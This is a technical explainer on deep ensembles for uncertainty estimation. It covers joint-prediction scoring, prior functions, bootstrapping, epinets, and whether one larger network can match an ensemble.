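| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 | 8.5 |
| Ensemble with prior functions and bootstrapping | 0.129 | 1.015 | 7.9 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 | 7.8 |

A *hypermodel* is a network that turns a random vector into the weights of another network. The marginal losses are nearly equal. A method that treats labels as independent should have a joint loss of about ten times its marginal loss, and the first four methods do. The plain ensemble's joint loss is hardly better than a single network's. Adding prior functions and bootstrapping gives 84% of the improvement that Langevin sampling gives, with far less computation. Expected calibration error does not reflect this difference. It was 0.078 for the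 single network and 0.085 for the ensemble with prior functions.

The set-up favours the improved ensemble because Osband and colleagues drew its prior functions from exactly the distribution that generated the data, which nobody can do for photographs. The gain is also concentrated where data are scarce. With two input dimensions, it was significant only for training sets of about 30 examples or fewer.

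The ranking held when Osband and colleagues changed the generating networks, trying seven activation functions and widths from 5 to 100 units without retuning the methods. Joint scores under one generator strongly predicted those under another. Marginal scores agreed only between similar generators and were sometimes anti-correlated.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) adapts the Testbed to test for missing data more directly. The 24 training inputs come from three of four clusters, and half the test clusters contain no training data. The adapted test uses *batch acquisition* instead of joint predictions: a method chooses several unlabelled points to label next.

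### Why decisions depend on joint predictions

Joint predictions matter most to someone who can act and learn from the result. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a simple bandit problem in which all but one of the actions are known to give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The remaining action gives that reward either always or never, with equal probability. The best plan is to try the unknown action first and keep choosing it if it gives the reward.

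The marginal prediction is 0.5 for every action, so someone who uses only marginal predictions has no reason to try the unknown action early. With 1,000 actions, finding it by choosing at random takes 1,000 steps on average. The expected *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action, is 250.

*Thompson sampling* avoids this by drawing one plausible hypothesis at each step and taking the action that is best under it. In half of the draws, the hypothesis is that the unknown action always gives a reward, so the learner soon tries it. The expected regret is 0.5, however many actions there are. With an ensemble, the learner picks one member at random and takes the action for which that member predicts the highest reward.

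Osband and colleagues ran Thompson sampling on the bandit problems described earlier with six of the Testbed methods, leaving out Langevin sampling because it needed too much computation. In the largest problems, with 50 input dimensions, methods with a lower joint loss on the Testbed had much lower regret, while marginal loss had no significant correlation with regret. The results were the same for problems with 2 and 10 input dimensions. This is only a correlation across six methods, but the joint losses came from two-dimensional data and still predicted regret in 50 dimensions.

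In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues prove this is a general problem. They construct a decision in which perfect marginal predictions lead to choices no better than random guessing. In their example, k labels are either all heads or all tails, and a player bets on each one. The reward is highest when exactly half the bets are right, so betting heads on half the labels and tails on the rest always earns the full reward of 1. A player who believes the labels are independent expects the same reward, 1 − 1/k, from every set of bets, and so picks at random. With two labels, this earns 0.5 on average.

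By contrast, acting on a joint prediction loses at most √(2·KL) compared with the best action, for any rewards between 0 and 1. Here KL is the divergence from the true posterior's joint prediction to the one used, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2.

### Prior functions step by step

A prior function gives the members something to disagree about where there are no data:

1. For each member, draw a second random network p_m and freeze its weights.
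2. Define the member's output as f_m(x) = g_m(x) + α p_m(x), where g_m is the trainable network and α is the *prior scale*.
3. Train g_m as usual, with the loss computed on f_m and the weight decay applied to g_m.
4. Keep adding α p_m(x) when the member makes predictions.

Near the training data, g_m learns to compensate for p_m, but training doesn't push it to do so elsewhere. Suppose two members have scaled prior outputs of 2 and −2 (dog logit minus cat logit) on some kind of photo, and the value that fits the data is 3. After training on such photos, the trainable parts output about 1 and 5, so both members output about 3. If the training set had no such photos and the trainable parts output about 0, the members would give dog probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

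p_m can be the fixed random function that He and colleagues derived for very wide networks, but more often it is an untrained network like the members. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025), a paper on choosing which examples to label next, uses 100 small networks, each with a prior function of the same design. On CIFAR-10, Dwaracherla and colleagues instead used a small convolutional network as the prior function for a much larger one.

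The prior scale α needs tuning. A larger α gives more disagreement before training, and the Testbed ensemble used 3/√β. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the score is not very sensitive to the scale as long as it is roughly right. The kind of prior function may matter more. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) argues that the choice of prior is critical for calibration and that researchers have relied too much on random ReLU networks. It proposes random networks with a single layer of wave-like features, whose smoothness the modeller can set directly.

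### Bootstrapping step by step

Bootstrapping varies the data instead. In the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues use for classification, each member minimises

Σ_i W_im ℓ_i(w_m) + λ‖w_m‖²

where W_im is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The modeller draws these weights once, before training starts, and keeps them fixed. Redrawing them at every step would average them out and leave all the members with the same data.

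The random weights make members disagree where labels are noisy. Suppose ten nearly identical photos carry six "dog" labels and four "cat" labels. Each member trains on a different half of the photos, so the share of dogs it learns varies with a standard deviation of about 0.15, close to the uncertainty that remains after ten labels. If all ten photos are labelled "dog", every member learns "dog" whichever half it trains on. Bootstrapping also produces no disagreement where there are no examples, so it needs prior functions as well.

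In regression, the modeller can keep every example and add fixed random noise to its label, drawn separately for each member. This avoids the data loss that made bootstrapping hurt the original deep ensembles. In classification, Jain and Bates avoid that loss by drawing the example weights from a continuous distribution, so every member still sees every example.

*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) trains an ordinary ensemble and uses its average as the prediction, so the method doesn't change the ensemble's accuracy. It then repeats a small part of each member's training on new data to estimate the variance that comes from the shared training set.

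### When the perturbed ensemble is exactly right

For linear regression, the two methods together give the exact posterior. Let the prior variance of each weight be σ² and the noise variance at input x be s²(x). Each member minimises

Σ_i (y_i + z_im − w·x_i)² / (2s²(x_i)) + ‖w − u_m‖² / (2σ²)

Here z_im is random label noise with variance s²(x_i), and u_m is a random draw from the prior. In a linear model, pulling the weights towards u_m instead of zero is equivalent to adding a prior function. By Proposition 1 of Dwaracherla and colleagues, each member's weights are then an exact draw from the posterior, so a large enough ensemble reproduces the whole distribution.

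The table gives the variance of the members' weights in the one-weight model from earlier, where the prior and noise variances are 1 and every input equals 1. It shows what each ingredient contributes.

| Ensemble | No data | 4 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior draws only | 1 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |
| Label noise only | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0098 |
| Both | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0099 |
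| Exact posterior | 1 | 0.20 | 0.0099 |

The ensemble's spread comes entirely from the prior draws when there are no data, and almost entirely from label noise when there are many data points. The proposition assumes the modeller knows the prior and the noise variance at every input, which is rarely true.

Scaling up the prior draws can make them fit one column without label noise. With four observations, multiplying their variance by 5 gives the correct 0.20. But the right factor depends on how informative the data are about each weight, and that can differ within one problem. If the data contain no information about a second weight, its posterior variance is 1. A factor of 5 then gives the correct variance for the first weight but makes the second's five times too large, while a factor of 1 gives the correct variance for the second but leaves the first at 0.04.

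Theorem 1 of Dwaracherla and colleagues turns this into a bound. For any ensemble with prior functions alone whose average is correct, the expected KL divergence from the true posterior is at least

½ Σ_i ln( (1 + Nγ̄) / (1 + Nγ_i) )

where γ_i is the expected signal-to-noise ratio of one observation along direction i of the weight space, and γ̄ is the average over directions. The bound is zero when the ratios are all equal. With Nγ equal to 4 and 0, as in the two-weight example, it is 0.29. Bootstrapping removes this error because the noise it adds follows the data.

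### Anchored ensembles

Pearce and colleagues reached a similar method from the Bayesian side. In their *anchored ensembles*, which they describe in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018), each member's weight decay pulls it towards its own random draw from the prior, called an anchor, instead of towards zero. The starting weights are a separate random draw. *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) writes the regression loss as the mean squared error plus

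(1/N) · (noise variance / prior variance) · ‖w_m − anchor_m‖²

This is the ordinary MAP penalty for regression, including the 1/N scaling, but centred on the anchor instead of zero. Anchoring therefore adds one line of code to a script that already uses weight decay, although the penalty has to be part of the loss and each anchor takes as much memory as the network.

*Which Model to Trust* (2021) reports that Pearce and colleagues proved that their method samples from the true posterior under two conditions, which neural networks partly meet. It also reports that their uncertainty estimates came extremely close to those of a Gaussian process, which they treated as the correct answer. In the one-weight model, however, drawing anchors from the prior only produces the result in the row for prior draws only, a variance of 0.04 instead of 0.20. *Edge-preserving Bayesian neural networks via hierarchical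 sparsity-promoting priors* (2026) describes the fuller method, which anchors each member and also perturbs its data, and notes that this method is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise.

### Scoring joint predictions on photos

Ten random inputs are a weak test of joint predictions when the inputs have many dimensions. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, explain this with a bag of coins that have different unknown biases. If the bag holds 1,000 coins, ten random draws will all be different coins about 96% of the time. One flip then gives no information about another, so treating the flips as independent does not make the forecast worse. In a logistic regression with five input dimensions, even 10,000 random inputs were too few to separate the optimal predictions from coin-flip guesses by a factor of two.

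Their solution, *dyadic sampling*, picks two inputs at random and draws the ten test inputs from those two, so each of the two usually appears several times. Repeating a single input would be too easy, because a forecaster could get the best possible score by ignoring which coin was flipped and assuming that all the coins shared one unknown bias. With two inputs, the forecaster must also know which labels are unrelated.

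Osband and colleagues applied this score to ten real datasets, including handwritten digits, wine quality and CIFAR-10. The tuned methods had almost equal marginal losses but very different joint losses. Across methods, joint losses on the Testbed and on real data had a correlation of 0.94. Prior functions also kept their advantage on larger training sets as the input dimension grew, so how much data counts as scarce depends on the dimension.

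On the Testbed, every copy of an input gets a fresh random label, but in real photo datasets the copies all share the one recorded label. Suppose people would label a blurred photo "dog" half the time and its recorded label is "dog". An ensemble whose members all correctly give "dog" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on each copy. If half the members wrongly give 0.99 and the other half 0.01, the loss is about 0.69 for all the copies together. The score therefore rewards treating noise as missing data. On real photos it can show whether the members disagree at all, but not whether a method separates noise from missing data.

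### CIFAR-10, with and without noisy labels

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on CIFAR-10, using dyadic sampling and training sets of 10 to 50,000 photos. With 100 members, plain ensembles and ensembles with prior functions had similar marginal losses, slightly lower than a single network's. On joint loss, the plain ensemble beat the single network, and the ensemble with prior functions was much better than both, especially with small training sets.

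With ten members, prior functions still clearly improved joint loss, but by less. Bootstrapping did not improve results further once the prior scale was well tuned. Dropping half of each member's examples made even the marginal predictions worse.

The result changed when some labels were noisier than others. Dwaracherla and colleagues gave 25% of the photos in five of the classes a random label from the other five. With ten members and the full training set, prior functions barely improved on the plain ensemble. Dropping 10% or 25% of the examples for each member clearly improved the joint predictions, and dropping 10% also improved the marginal predictions. Theorem 1 describes this situation, in which the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs. On the Testbed, where they flipped a quarter of one class's labels, prior functions alone still clearly improved the joint predictions. Bootstrapping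 improved them further but did not significantly improve the marginal predictions.

These experiments explain a disagreement about whether bootstrapping works. In 2020, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran found that bootstrapped deep ensembles were not better than plain ones and could even be worse. Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that that study used small ensembles, clean labels and marginal predictions. All three conditions work against bootstrapping. Clean labels leave little noise for it to represent, averaging a few members cannot make up for the accuracy each one loses by seeing less data, and marginal scores barely reflect the benefit. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with 1% random labels, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that bootstrapping hurt the marginal predictions of small ensembles but helped those of larger ones. It also improved the joint predictions.

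Withholding data from ensemble members can hurt performance in other settings too. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) trained ensembles to play Atari games and hid a quarter of the experience from each member. Performance fell in the games it tested, though it could not attribute the drop to one cause. Bootstrapping is therefore worth trying when label noise varies between inputs and the ensemble has enough members, but prior functions are the better first step when data are scarce.

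Bootstrapping may also be preferable for someone who cannot tune the prior scale for the problem at hand. When Dwaracherla and colleagues used a single setting for all the Testbed problems instead of tuning for each one, the ensemble with both bootstrapping and prior functions did best.

### ImageNet and the epinet

In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues tested the largest ensembles. They trained 100 ResNet-50s on ImageNet from separate random starts and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100. The joint loss, measured with dyadic sampling, fell as the ensemble grew, but a single network with a much smaller addition achieved a far lower one.

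That addition is the *epinet*, a small network attached to a trained one. It receives the features from the last hidden layer together with an *epistemic index* z, a list of 30 random numbers. The output is

f(x, z) = base network(x) + learned part(features, z) + fixed prior function(x, z)

Each draw of z acts like one member of an ensemble. The joint prediction for all ten inputs is the product of their probabilities under the same z, averaged over many draws. The base network runs only once per image, and 1,000 draws accounted for less than half of the computation.

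The epinet trained for 9 passes through the data with the ResNet's weights frozen, compared with 90 passes for the ResNet itself. The combination had fewer weights than two ResNet-50s and a much lower joint loss than the ensemble of 100. Adding the epinet changed the marginal loss very little. Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 followed the same pattern. Osband and colleagues also tuned four other single-network methods for joint loss, including dropout, and none matched the epinet. The best of them, which models label noise that varies with the input, came close to the ensemble of 100.

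The epinet has prior functions and the ImageNet ensemble does not, so this comparison does not show that the epinet would beat 100 members with prior functions. On the Testbed, where Osband and colleagues compared the epinet with such ensembles, it still gave better joint predictions for the same amount of computation. The shared labels are a second reason for caution, because a score based on them never penalises mistaking noise for missing data. As one would expect from such a score, sharpening the epinet's predictions with a calibration temperature below 1 improved its joint loss far more than its marginal loss.

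The results from decision problems don't depend on copied labels. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* compared the methods in bandits and small reinforcement learning tasks, and the epinet performed as well as large ensembles or better, with orders of magnitude less computation. Better joint predictions on the Testbed were again associated with better decisions. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) uses epistemic neural networks to choose batches of molecules to test. Joint predictions matter because testing two molecules that will succeed or fail together teaches less than testing two unrelated ones.

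### Why joint predictions can need more members

A marginal prediction is an average of M numbers, and a few members are enough to estimate it well. A joint prediction also has to cover the combinations of labels that remain plausible, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs.

Suppose the data leave a photo's label open, so that half of the plausible networks are sure it shows a dog and half are sure it shows a cat. For ten unrelated photos of this kind, only one plausible network in 1,024 gets every label right. If a share q of plausible networks is right, an ensemble of M random ones contains no right member with probability (1 − q)^M:

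| Task | Share that is right | No right member, M = 5 | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photo | 1/2 | 3% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Ten copies drawn from two photos | 1/4 | 24% | 6% | Almost 0% |
| Ten unrelated photos | 1/1,024 | 99.5% | 99% | 91% |

If no member is right, the ensemble gives the true combination zero probability here, and its joint loss is infinite. Real members are less certain, so the loss is large but finite. The middle row describes dyadic sampling, where going from five members to ten or thirty still matters after the marginal loss has almost stopped falling.

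More members help only if their distribution is wide enough to include the right answer. The size sweep on the Testbed used plain ensembles, and the gains became too small to detect after ten members. Adding networks to a plain ensemble mostly describes the same narrow distribution more precisely. When Dwaracherla and colleagues went from 10 to 100 members on CIFAR-10, the advantage of prior functions over the plain ensemble in joint prediction grew. They also used 100 members on the Testbed, which is practical with small networks. For a large network, an epinet or another method that shares most of the weights is a more practical way to get that many samples.

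## When is one larger network better than an ensemble?

An ensemble of five networks nearly always outperforms a single member, but it uses five times the compute. A fairer comparison is with one larger network that uses as much compute as the whole ensemble.

### What M networks cost

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training compute and stored weights grow in proportion to M. The compute for each prediction does too. Monte Carlo dropout also needs several passes per prediction, but it stores only one set of weights.

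Doubling the width of every layer gives about four times as many weights, because most weights connect a unit in one layer to a unit in the next. One network of double width therefore has about as many weights as four ensemble members of the original width.

| Cost | M members with P weights each | One network with M × P weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights to store | MP | MP |
| Compute per prediction | M small passes | One pass, about M times as large |
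| Compute per pass through the training data | M times that of one member | About M times that of one member |
| Use of several machines | Each member trains alone | The machines exchange data throughout |

In theory, one large network and an ensemble of the same total size need nearly the same amount of compute, so the choice depends on which predicts better. In practice, the ensemble is easier to run in parallel, and its members can be trained one after another on a machine too small for the large network.

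### Matching a single network to an ensemble

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan et al., 2022) compares ensembles with single networks that predict equally well, rather than with ones that use equal compute, to find out whether ensembles have any other advantage.

They trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each, and built ensembles of four or five networks from these runs. They also collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained. For shifted test data, they used new photos gathered by the original procedure (CIFAR10.1 and ImageNetV2), photos of the same classes from another source (CINIC10), and artificially corrupted images.

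Their first test concerned the uncertainty of a prediction, which they scored as 1 − Σp². This score is zero when one class has all the probability. With it, the ensemble's uncertainty equals its members' average uncertainty plus the variance between their predictions. For the three members that gave dog 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the uncertainties are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.42, which average 0.36. The ensemble's uncertainty is 0.48, and the difference of 0.12 is the members' disagreement.

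Ensemble members disagree more on shifted images than on ordinary ones, mainly because each network is less confident on shifted images, which its own probabilities already show. When Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly identical, and the remaining differences were a few percent or statistically insignificant. If disagreement added information about unfamiliar data, it should have been higher on the shifted images in this comparison.

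In their check, the posterior variance from exact Bayesian inference stayed higher on shifted data after the same adjustment, so the ensemble's members were not acting like true posterior samples. But these datasets all contain classes seen in training, so the result doesn't show that disagreement is redundant on images unlike any training class, such as the house numbers on which Fort and colleagues found that independent networks disagreed strongly.

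In the second test, Abe and colleagues checked whether an ensemble and a larger network improve predictions on the same images. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single WideResNet-18-4 had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1. For each image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The correlation between these improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the shifted images of CIFAR10.1, about as high as between two ensembles of equal quality. So a larger network also tends to do better on the images where ensemble members disagree.

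The third test measured robustness. A network's accuracy on shifted images usually rises almost linearly with its accuracy on ordinary ones. Ensembles fell on the same line as single networks, with trend coefficients that differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also had no extra robustness in NLL, Brier score or calibration. Mixing architectures in one ensemble didn't change this.

Abe and colleagues still call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and they acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, describe Abe and colleagues' wide network as a ResNet-18 with four times the width, which implies about 16 times the weights of one ensemble member, or four times those of the whole ensemble.

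All these scores also assess predictions one input at a time. A single network of any size predicts the outcomes for different inputs independently, so it cannot replace an ensemble in decisions that depend on joint predictions unless it has an addition such as an epinet.

### Splitting a fixed number of weights

Lobacheva and colleagues compared ensembles with the same total number of weights. They trained VGG networks and WideResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, tuning weight decay and dropout separately for each width. They found that several medium-sized networks beat one large network in both calibrated NLL and accuracy, and called this the *memory split advantage*. It held even when the total was smaller than one standard network, and the best number of networks was usually much higher than one.

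Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in language models trained on 200 million tokens. The table uses the curves the two groups fitted to their results. One unit is a standard VGG with 15.3 million weights or a language model with 300 million. The values for language-model ensembles are based on the assumption that the gap to the limit shrinks exactly as 1/M.

| Total weights, in units | VGG on CIFAR-100, one network | VGG, ensemble of standard networks | Language model, one network | Language model, ensemble |
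|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.99 | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.91 | 3.47 | 3.41 |

Enlarging a single network also leads to a worse limit than adding ensemble members. By the fitted curve, an infinitely wide VGG would have a calibrated NLL of 0.99, which an ensemble of two or three standard networks reaches. The corresponding limit for one language model is 3.43, and Kim and colleagues measured a lower loss with an ensemble of only three members.

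Kim and colleagues tuned the large single models carefully, which makes them a strong baseline. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, their model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. Raising weight decay to 3.2 fixed this, and loss then fell steadily as the models grew.

Two 300-million-weight models have as many weights in total as one 600-million-weight model, but they took twice as much compute to train, because the best smaller model made 16 passes through the data and the best larger model made 8. Kim and colleagues studied the case where compute is plentiful and text is scarce, so the extra compute doesn't matter much there. If new text is available, using the compute to train on more data may be better than either option.

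These results are compatible with those of Abe and colleagues, whose single network matched the ensemble with about four times as many weights. Splitting the budget works when a single network is already so large for its dataset that widening it further helps little, but it fails when the members become too small to learn the task.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) finds that either a wider model or an ensemble can be better in a simplified setting with fixed data. Widening a single model worked better at low compute budgets, while ensembling worked better at larger budgets when the single model's width was capped. With a cap 16 times higher and at most 32 ensemble members, the widest single model beat ensembles of narrower models at large budgets. Comparisons between ensembles and large models can therefore depend on which sizes the experiment allowed.

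Finding the best split doesn't require training every combination. Lobacheva and colleagues trained six networks of each size, extrapolated the power laws in M, and usually predicted the best split or one next to it. The loss from choosing the neighbouring split was negligible.

### Why simple theory favours one network

Two groups studied this choice in *random-feature models*, which are networks with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Only the last layer is trained, by ordinary linear regression, which makes the mathematics tractable.

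Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, prove that if the total number of features is fixed and the L2 penalty is tuned, expected error rises as the features are split among more networks, so a single network is always best. Averaging M members divides the variance by M, but a single network with M times as many features reduces it by more if the penalty is set to keep the bias constant.

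Splitting a fixed number of features among ensemble members can increase the error only slightly. When each member has far more features than there are training examples, the error depends almost entirely on the total number of features. Ruben and colleagues divided 1,024 features among increasing numbers of members to classify CIFAR-10 images into two groups. The lowest achievable error rose noticeably only when the number of features per member fell to about the number of training examples or below.

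Below that point, splitting the features among several networks noticeably raises the error. Their formula for CIFAR-10 implies that ten times as many features cut the error by about 21% if they all go into one network, but by about 11% if the number of networks and the size of each grow equally. However, the ensembles came close to their best error over a wider range of penalty strengths, so poor tuning raised their error less.

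The theorem contradicts what Lobacheva and colleagues measured in real networks, so one of its assumptions must fail there. Ruben and colleagues point to feature learning. A random-feature model never changes its hidden layer, whereas separately trained deep networks can learn different features of a cat, which an ensemble then combines. The discrepancy could also come from imperfect tuning of the large network.

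Dern and colleagues study models with more features than training examples. They prove that, without weight decay, an infinitely large ensemble of such models makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a small weight decay the two can differ, but by at most an amount proportional to it. For finite sizes without weight decay, one model with M times the features has the same average prediction as an M-member ensemble and about the same variance, so their errors should be nearly equal. Three-layer networks also behaved this way in an experiment on 12,000 California house prices.

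The same work changes what disagreement means. Without weight decay, a member's prediction averaged over its random features equals that of the infinitely wide model, so the variance between members measures how far a finite model is from an infinitely wide one. If the features are Gaussian, the variance at an input x is

V(x) · ‖h‖² / (F − N − 1)

where F is the number of features per member, N is the number of training examples, ‖h‖² is a measure of the size of the fitted function, and V(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process. The ensemble then ranks inputs in the same order as a Bayesian method, because V(x) is the only part that depends on x. But the size of the disagreement depends on F. With 100 training examples, going from 200 features to 10,000 makes it 100 times smaller, although V(x) hasn't changed.

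For more realistic features, such as ReLU units, even the ranking can differ from that of the Gaussian process. Dern and colleagues conclude that, in general, the variance is not a conventional measure of uncertainty. Their result explains why the improvements in Abe and colleagues' experiment were so similar, but only for models that do not learn features.

### Does disagreement vanish in large networks?

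Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement also collapses in ordinary networks as they grow. If each member of an ensemble is the average of eight networks, the variance between members is an eighth of the variance between single networks. Kirsch divided 24 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their disagreement on images of house numbers moved towards zero, and it became slightly worse at separating those images from CIFAR-10 images.

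Kirsch suggests that a wide network acts as an implicit ensemble, because each layer sums over many units much as an ensemble averages over members. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles. To test this, Kirsch trained ten fully connected networks at each of several widths on MNIST digits. Wider networks disagreed less with one another on ordinary digits, ambiguous digits, pictures of clothing and house numbers, while accuracy stayed about the same.

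Disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better as width increased, even though the gap between their average scores shrank. A threshold such as "refer the case to a person if disagreement exceeds 0.1" would therefore fail if the network size changed, but ranking inputs by disagreement might work as well as before.

Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from the widest one by training masks that select some of its weights. These smaller networks disagreed with each other almost as much as the members of a separately trained ensemble. This disagreement is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since the training rewarded the masks for being different, and Kirsch acknowledges that the result does not prove the mechanism.

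Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a much slower decline in disagreement in language models. At their fitted rates, a model with 100 times as many weights retains 40% to 58% of the disagreement, whereas the Gaussian random-feature formula predicts about 1%. They argue that ensembles become more competitive with a single larger model as scale increases, because the error that averaging cannot remove falls faster than the disagreement.

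Disagreement between ensemble members isn't a good measure of missing data just because it shrinks slowly. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' character-level models, adding training text beyond about 25 bytes per weight hardly changed the disagreement. Uncertainty caused by missing data should fall as data accumulate, so much of this disagreement must have another source.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that the disagreement between members can come from their starting weights. Members agree wherever the training loss determines the prediction, and elsewhere they keep the randomness they started with. If the starting weights have standard deviation α and the prior has standard deviation τ, the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times what it should be. For example, if α is a tenth of τ, the variance is 100 times too small. Anchored ensembles avoid this by drawing from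 the prior.

Architecture also matters. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that graph networks trained from different starting points have different weights but compute nearly the same function, so an ensemble of them carries little more information than one network.

One remedy is to make members differ on purpose. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) trains each member on a different fraction of each batch, keeping the examples with the highest loss. The fractions range from half the batch to all of it. Each member then represents a different guess about how far future data will depart from the training data. These ensembles beat plain ones at detecting unfamiliar images and at choosing which medical cases to leave unclassified.

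### The ratio of disagreement to error

Someone who has trained one good network may want to know whether more copies are worth it. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, answer this for classifiers that combine their members by majority vote. They define two quantities:

- The *disagreement-error ratio* is the fraction of inputs on which two members give different labels, divided by the members' average error rate.
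- The *ensemble improvement rate* is the fraction of the average error that voting removes.

They prove that the improvement rate is never higher than the ratio. For C classes, it is also at least

(2(C − 1)/C) · ratio − (3C − 4)/C

If ensemble members are wrong on 10% of inputs and two members disagree on 5%, the ratio of disagreement to error is 0.5, and voting can remove at most half the errors. If they disagree on 15%, the ratio is 1.5, and voting removes at least half the errors with two classes but at least 10% with ten classes.

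The proof requires *competence*, which roughly means that inputs on which a minority of members are wrong are at least as common as inputs on which a similarly sized minority are right. Theisen and colleagues found that this held in every ensemble they checked. The ratio and the improvement rate had a correlation of at least 0.96 in six of eight settings.

The ratio depended strongly on whether the networks *interpolate*, meaning they classify every training example correctly. Theisen and colleagues trained ensembles of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many widths and batch sizes. Every ensemble with a ratio below 1 consisted of interpolating networks. The ratio peaked near the point where networks first become able to interpolate and dropped quickly beyond it. Samples from long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, which do not interpolate, had ratios above 1 and gained a lot from voting.

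This test needs only two trained networks and some labelled test data. A low ratio means that adding members will do little to improve accuracy. The extra members may still improve NLL, because averaging probabilities can correct overconfidence without changing any predicted labels.

### Sharing weights between members

Several methods try to keep the ensemble's benefits while storing little more than one network. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one set of weights, and each member only rescales them. A 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix needs 2,000 extra numbers per member, so four members add less than 1% to its storage.

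Members that share this much may be unable to differ much. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) finds that BatchEnsemble closely matches a single network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar data. On MNIST, its members had nearly identical weights and predictions. In Fredsgaard and Schmidt's holdout comparison, BatchEnsemble had a worse NLL than a full deep ensemble (0.259 against 0.221). Abe and colleagues found that it was no more robust to shifted data than a single network with the same performance on unshifted data.

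*Packed ensembles* divide each layer of one network into groups that do not exchange information, which creates several narrower networks in one model. This is a convenient way to split a fixed budget. It should work well where Lobacheva and colleagues' memory splits did, and poorly when the narrow networks are too small for the task.

Shallow ensembles copy only the last layer or last few layers of a network. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) describes their benefits as weaker and less consistent than those of deep ensembles, and notes that single networks sometimes outperform shallow ensembles when the data shift.

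An ensemble may be unnecessary if the only goal is to detect unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg place some single-network methods in the top tier for this task. These methods measure how far the network's internal features for an input lie from those for the training data, which takes only one forward pass.

### Ensembles of pretrained models

Most people who work with large models start from pretrained weights. If every ensemble member starts from the same pretrained model, the members are not independently initialised, so the argument that separate runs reach different solutions no longer fully applies.

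An ensemble may bring little benefit even if its members are pretrained independently. Theisen and colleagues fine-tuned 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pretrained from its own random start, on seven text-classification tasks. The disagreement-error ratio was below 1 on every task, and voting improved accuracy only a little. The models were easily large enough to fit these small datasets perfectly.

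Ensemble members vary even less when they share pretraining. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained copies of one partly trained model and found that the copies disagreed less the later they branched off, following a predictable power law. They expect the same problem in *LoRA ensembles*, in which each member adds small trainable matrices to one frozen pretrained model. These members can represent uncertainty about the fine-tuning data, but they all inherit the same mistakes from pretraining.

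A *model soup* averages the weights of several fine-tuned models into one network, so prediction takes no more compute than for a single model. This can work when the models' weights stay close together. Averaging the weights of independently trained networks would usually fail, because the loss rises steeply along the straight line between their weights. *Asymmetric Duos* reports that soups often perform about as well as averaging the fine-tuned models' predictions, although both gain less than an ensemble of networks trained from scratch.

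An ensemble can still help when a model is trained further on a narrow subject. Kim and colleagues continued pretraining on a collection of mathematical text. An ensemble whose members trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the default method trained on all 73 billion. Some of that gain came from repeating the data rather than from averaging.

Few people can pretrain several large models from scratch, but they can combine public models instead. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues formed some of their ensembles by pairing models of similar size from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, which have compatible vocabularies. Such a pair needs no further training, but it isn't a deep ensemble in the strict sense, because the models differ in training data and method as well as random seed. Their disagreement reflects all of these differences.
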